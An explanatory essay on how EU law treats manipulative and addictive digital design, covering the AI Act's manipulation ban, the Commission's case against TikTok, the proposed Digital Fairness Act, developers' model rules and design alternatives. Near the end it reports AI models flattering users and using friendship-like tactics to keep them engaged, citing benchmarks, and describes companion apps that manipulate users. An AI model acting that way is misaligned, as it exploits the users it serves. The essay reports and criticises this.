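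The guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. Under the guidelines, authorities should judge whether harm is significant by its severity, scale and duration, the vulnerability of the people affected, and whether small harms accumulate.

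Some research on the article describes earlier drafts that differ from the final law. The original proposal covered only subliminal techniques and only physical or psychological harm. *Regulating AI*, by Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, quotes the European Parliament's 2023 version, which is close to the final one but exempted some approved therapies. The final article has no such exemption, although an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act protects lawful medical treatment.

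Neither version defines manipulation or deception. Zhong and colleagues suggest that deceiving people means giving them false information, while manipulating them means distorting how they reach a judgement. On this view, an app deceives the woman who scrolls at midnight if it falsely tells her that her friends are online. An app that makes her decide before a countdown ends may manipulate her without stating anything false.

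### What counts as a subliminal technique

In psychology, a subliminal stimulus is one that affects people who are unaware of having perceived it. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) argue that a ban limited to such stimuli would miss most of the influence that worries people. Subliminal stimuli have weak effects that tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and they seem to trigger an action only if the person already intends it. It is also hard to say which stimuli are subliminal, because a tired driver may miss a sound that a rested one would hear.

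Bermúdez and colleagues therefore propose a broader definition. A technique that aims to influence behaviour is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of at least one of three things: that someone is trying to influence them, how the influence works, or how it affects their decisions, values or beliefs.

Uber has shown drivers who were about to stop work messages such as "You are $6 away from making $40". The driver reads the message consciously, but may not realise that an arbitrary target makes stopping feel like a loss. Such a message is subliminal on the broad definition but not on the narrow one. The same is true of messages that a company has selected through repeated testing, because users tend not to know how the company arrived at them.

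The definition's weak point is its condition about how an influence works. Few people could explain why a tune in an advertisement cheers them up, so the definition seems to make most advertising subliminal. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that the Act bans subliminal techniques only when they distort behaviour and are likely to do harm. That reply works, but it makes the ban's scope depend mostly on distortion and harm rather than on whether a technique is subliminal.

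They were also interpreting a 2022 draft, in which "subliminal" was the only word that could make the ban apply to other kinds of manipulation. Since the final text names manipulative and deceptive techniques separately, a court has less reason to read "subliminal" broadly.

The definition is more useful as a checklist for designers, which is what Bermúdez and colleagues mainly intended. In it, the designer asks whether the system predictably influences decisions, whether users are likely to be unaware of it in any of the three ways, and whether it significantly reduces their ability to act on their own values. If all three answers are yes, the designer should assess the risk of harm. Even if the last answer is no, the designer should keep monitoring the system, because its effects can change as people use it.

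### A clear case and a doubtful one

The clear case, from the Commission's briefings on its original proposal, is an AI system that plays a sound a lorry driver cannot hear, which pushes the driver to stay on the road longer than is safe. The doubtful case is a companion app that hints it has one more thing to tell a user when she types that she is going to sleep.

| Element | Inaudible sound in the cab | Companion's hint |
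|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal on any definition | Probably manipulative, and deceptive if the app has nothing to tell her |
| Distortion | The driver keeps driving | She keeps talking |
| Impaired decision | The driver cannot take account of the sound | Unclear, because she knows the time and her own plan |
| Significant harm | A crash is reasonably likely | Unlikely from one evening |

The lorry example is legally clear, but subliminal effects are so weak that the sound might do nothing, in which case it would be unlikely to cause harm. Zhong and colleagues found no concrete evidence that anyone had used AI for subliminal manipulation, though they suggest that AI could make such manipulation more effective by adjusting the stimulus to each person's threshold of perception.

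The companion's case depends largely on the phrase "informed decision". Material distortion is a concept from EU consumer law, which is concerned with whether people had the information they needed to make a purchase. Bermúdez and colleagues wanted to extend it to any serious impairment of a person's ability to act on their own values, but the final text kept the reference to informed decisions. The woman lacks one relevant fact, that the company may have chosen the hint because it prolongs conversations. Otherwise, she has the information she needs but has trouble acting on it. However, an explanatory paragraph in the Act mentions people who are aware of a technique but cannot control or resist it. Judges can use such paragraphs to interpret the article, so a court could decide either way.

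The requirement of significant harm is the larger obstacle. In the farewell experiments, the hint prolonged conversations by less than a minute and a half. A regulator would have a much better case against an app that kept a depressed teenager talking until three every morning for months. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances, but it too requires significant harm.

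The ban's requirement of significant harm is easy to overlook. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke, and contrasts acceptable nudges with manipulation that would put the chatbot under the ban. One of its examples of manipulation is "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family." This is an unkind thing to tell a patient, but a message that gets someone to do their hand exercises would not normally cause significant harm. The paper states the harm requirement correctly elsewhere, so its examples are better read as ethical advice than as a guide to what is illegal.

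### The case against TikTok

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the risks that their design creates for users and take effective steps to reduce them. The Commission can therefore act against a platform without proving that it impaired any particular person's decision.

On 6 February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling "rewards" people with new content and could push them into "autopilot mode". Unless TikTok changes the design, its parent company ByteDance could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped to take as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. TikTok called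 the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

"Autopilot" describes a single swipe better than a whole evening of swiping, during which people have many chances to stop. Mbioh (2026) makes a related criticism of the Digital Services Act, arguing that it treats addiction as the mechanical result of certain features, when addiction emerges from people, their social lives and the technology together. The Commission's case may not need to show that users are on autopilot, though, because a feature can create a serious risk even if most people who use it are acting as they intend.

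The European Commission has since widened the case. In July it added preliminary findings about the protection of minors, according to Isola (2026) in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* On 6 November it published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, which concerns "rabbit holes", or long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. An official said that the investigation was "addressing a business model" built on engagement, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. None of these findings is final, and TikTok can still contest them. The Commission has reached similar preliminary views on addictive design at three very large platforms in all, according to AEPD's *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*.

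Isola's reading of TikTok's risk report shows how hard it is to check whether a safeguard works. TikTok uses software that is supposed to break up runs of similar videos. The report rates the remaining risk as only medium, and cites as evidence how many videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But these runs can consist entirely of videos that break no rule, so the number of removals does not show whether people still get one sad video after another. TikTok also reports how many people use its well-being tools, but not whether the tools help them.

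### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission announced a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026 (*Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). If they adopt it, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

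Two provisions of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would fit the companion's hint much better than the AI Act does. Article 10 would ban any business, not only platforms, from using online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 3(3) would make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A regulator could therefore object to a trick even if the woman loses only time. The proposal also lists ten practices that would always be illegal, including repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). That ban might cover a companion that pleads again after every goodbye, but perhaps not one that pleads only once.

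Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a report on a leaked draft, describes the AI systems concerned as ones that prolong use by simulating a relationship. Companies would generally have to let users switch these features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience.

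Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch for addictive features leaves the work to users and could repeat the failure of cookie banners. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features off by default. The objection is strong because people often keep the default. Still, an off switch can help people who use it early in the evening rather than at midnight. Most people used the optional limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but the researchers helped them, and a company that earns money from attention has no reason to be as helpful.

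The rules for children are stricter. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, guidelines under the Digital Services Act recommend switching off autoplay, streaks and push notifications for minors by default. The guidelines also advise platforms to give more weight to what children say they want to see than to how they behave. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that two recent proposals, the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the binding part of an EU law.

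### What developers say they want

Two leading developers have published rules for their models that go beyond what the law requires. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake, though people may rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning, and it should treat any reluctance to disclose how it is influencing someone as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude may not direct it to manipulate their users against those users' interests.

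OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. Instructions are a better guide than minutes of use, but the woman's may conflict, as when she asks the assistant at dinner to help her sleep and at midnight to recommend another series.

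A model that went by her latest instruction might help her stay up. A model that went by what she would endorse on reflection might give more weight to what she said at dinner, but its justification would be a prediction of her approval, which is weak when it could ask her. In practice, both documents allow the same sensible reply, which is to mention her plan once and then respect her answer.

Publishing rules for a model does not guarantee that it will follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the company released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Two independent benchmarks from that year also found problems. *DarkBench*, by Kran and colleagues, used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of manipulative or self-serving behaviour, including attempts to keep users by acting as their friend. On average, it found such behaviour in 48% of conversations.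 *HumanAgencyBench*, by Sturgeon and colleagues, rated Anthropic's models highest overall for supporting users' agency but lowest for avoiding manipulation of users' values.

Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. Short test conversations also can't measure the effects of talking to the same assistant every night for a year. A better test would follow people over months and compare what they asked for at the start with what they got.

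### Design alternatives

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with *boosts*, which teach people a skill they can use on their own. In a 2001 study, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer taught people to work out risks by picturing numbers of people instead of probabilities. These learners retained the skill better than others who had learned a formula. An assistant could teach the woman to make if-then plans, which she could keep using after deleting the app. But a boost takes effort to learn, and she still has to use it when she least feels like it.

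The political scientist Peter John and the behavioural scientist Sanchayan Banerjee introduced the term *nudge plus* for a nudge combined with a prompt to reflect. Before dimming the screen, an assistant might ask the woman how she wants to feel tomorrow. In an online experiment that Banerjee and colleagues published in 2023, reflecting before a nudge led people in Britain to choose more sustainable meals. It is unclear whether this would work as well for a nightly choice, since a question may lose its effect after people have answered it many times.

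Designers can also add *friction*, a small obstacle that slows an action. The app *one sec* makes people wait a few seconds when they open a distracting app, then asks whether they want to continue. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 of its users for six weeks. Users closed the distracting app after 36% of their attempts to open one, and by the last week they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first. The study had no comparison group, and its participants had chosen to use *one sec*. In a follow-up experiment with 500 people, the option to turn back had the largest effect and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to deliberate did not. Friction may therefore work mainly by giving people an easy way to act on an intention they already have.

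Friction can protect a person's plans or obstruct them, as when a subscription takes six steps to cancel. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes a calendar that asks people to confirm before they override their planned rest days, as part of a design in which they can approve, contest or overrule the help they get. The confirmation is easy to justify if they planned the rest days themselves. The paper presents a blueprint and does not test whether it works.

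Disclosure takes little effort, but it probably protects people less than its supporters hope, because defaults work about as well when people know about them. If software keeps changing its messages, a notice about each one would also soon become tiresome. It would be more informative to tell people once what the software is designed to maximise and which methods it may use. Users could then decide whether they want the software at all.

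### Three versions of a sleep assistant

All of these techniques depend on what the software counts as success. Suppose an assistant can send the woman one of three messages at 10:45 p.m. and has tried each on 100 nights. The numbers are invented.

| Message | Extra minutes in the app per night | Nights in bed by eleven |
|---|---|---|
| "I noticed something strange about your sleep. Want to hear it?" | 9 | 30 |
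| "Another late night could damage your heart." | 2 | 60 |
| "You wanted to be up at six." | 1 | 50 |

**An assistant that serves engagement** would choose the message about something strange. This is cheap to build, because the app records minutes automatically, and it might do well commercially for a long time. The woman loses sleep, but she may not notice the app's role, since it talks about sleep every evening and she might blame herself for staying up. The company risks losing her if she works out what is happening, and the Digital Fairness Act could make the message illegal.

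**An assistant that serves a goal its designers set** would choose the warning about her heart, because it gets her to bed most often. She would sleep more but be frightened every night, and the message exaggerates the harm of one late night. Marsfeldt and colleagues would consider it manipulation, because they hold that health nudges should be truthful, proportionate and free of appeals to fear. The fixed goal would also suit some people badly. A nurse on night shifts cannot be in bed by eleven, and a parent of small children may have no other quiet time than the hour after eleven.

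This version could also be expensive to bring to market. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that general encouragement does not make a chatbot a medical device in the EU, but that software that manages a patient's behaviour in a more tailored way is more likely to count as one. If the makers of this version intended it to treat insomnia, they might need clinical evidence and an outside review.

**An assistant that serves a goal the user set and can revise** would first ask the woman what she wants and which methods she accepts. If she rules out scare tactics, it would choose the reminder about getting up at six. Marsfeldt and colleagues give a similar message, which refers to the patient's own goal of walking daily, as an example of an acceptable nudge. In the bedtime example, the reminder gets her to bed on time on ten fewer nights in every hundred than the warning would. She might reasonably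 accept this loss to avoid being frightened, but some people would prefer the warning.

Letting her revise the goal makes her progress harder to measure. Suppose she aims for eleven and goes to bed at midnight, 60 minutes late. She then changes the goal to 11.40 and goes to bed at 11.55. The gap has shrunk by 75%, to 15 minutes, but she is going to bed only five minutes earlier. The students who learned to plan their bedtimes also moved their target bedtimes. She may be setting a more honest goal, so the assistant should not resist the change, but it should report her actual bedtime along with the gap.

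If she can loosen the goal at midnight, she may do so every night. The assistant could also make a new goal take effect the next day, as the limits did in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, while still letting her silence it at once.

The company bears most of the remaining burden. It has to ask questions that some users will find tedious, and it learns more slowly because each person allows different methods. A successful assistant may also get very little use, since a woman who is asleep by eleven is not opening the app. Advertising would then bring in little money, so the company would probably have to charge a subscription and persuade people to keep paying for something they hardly notice.
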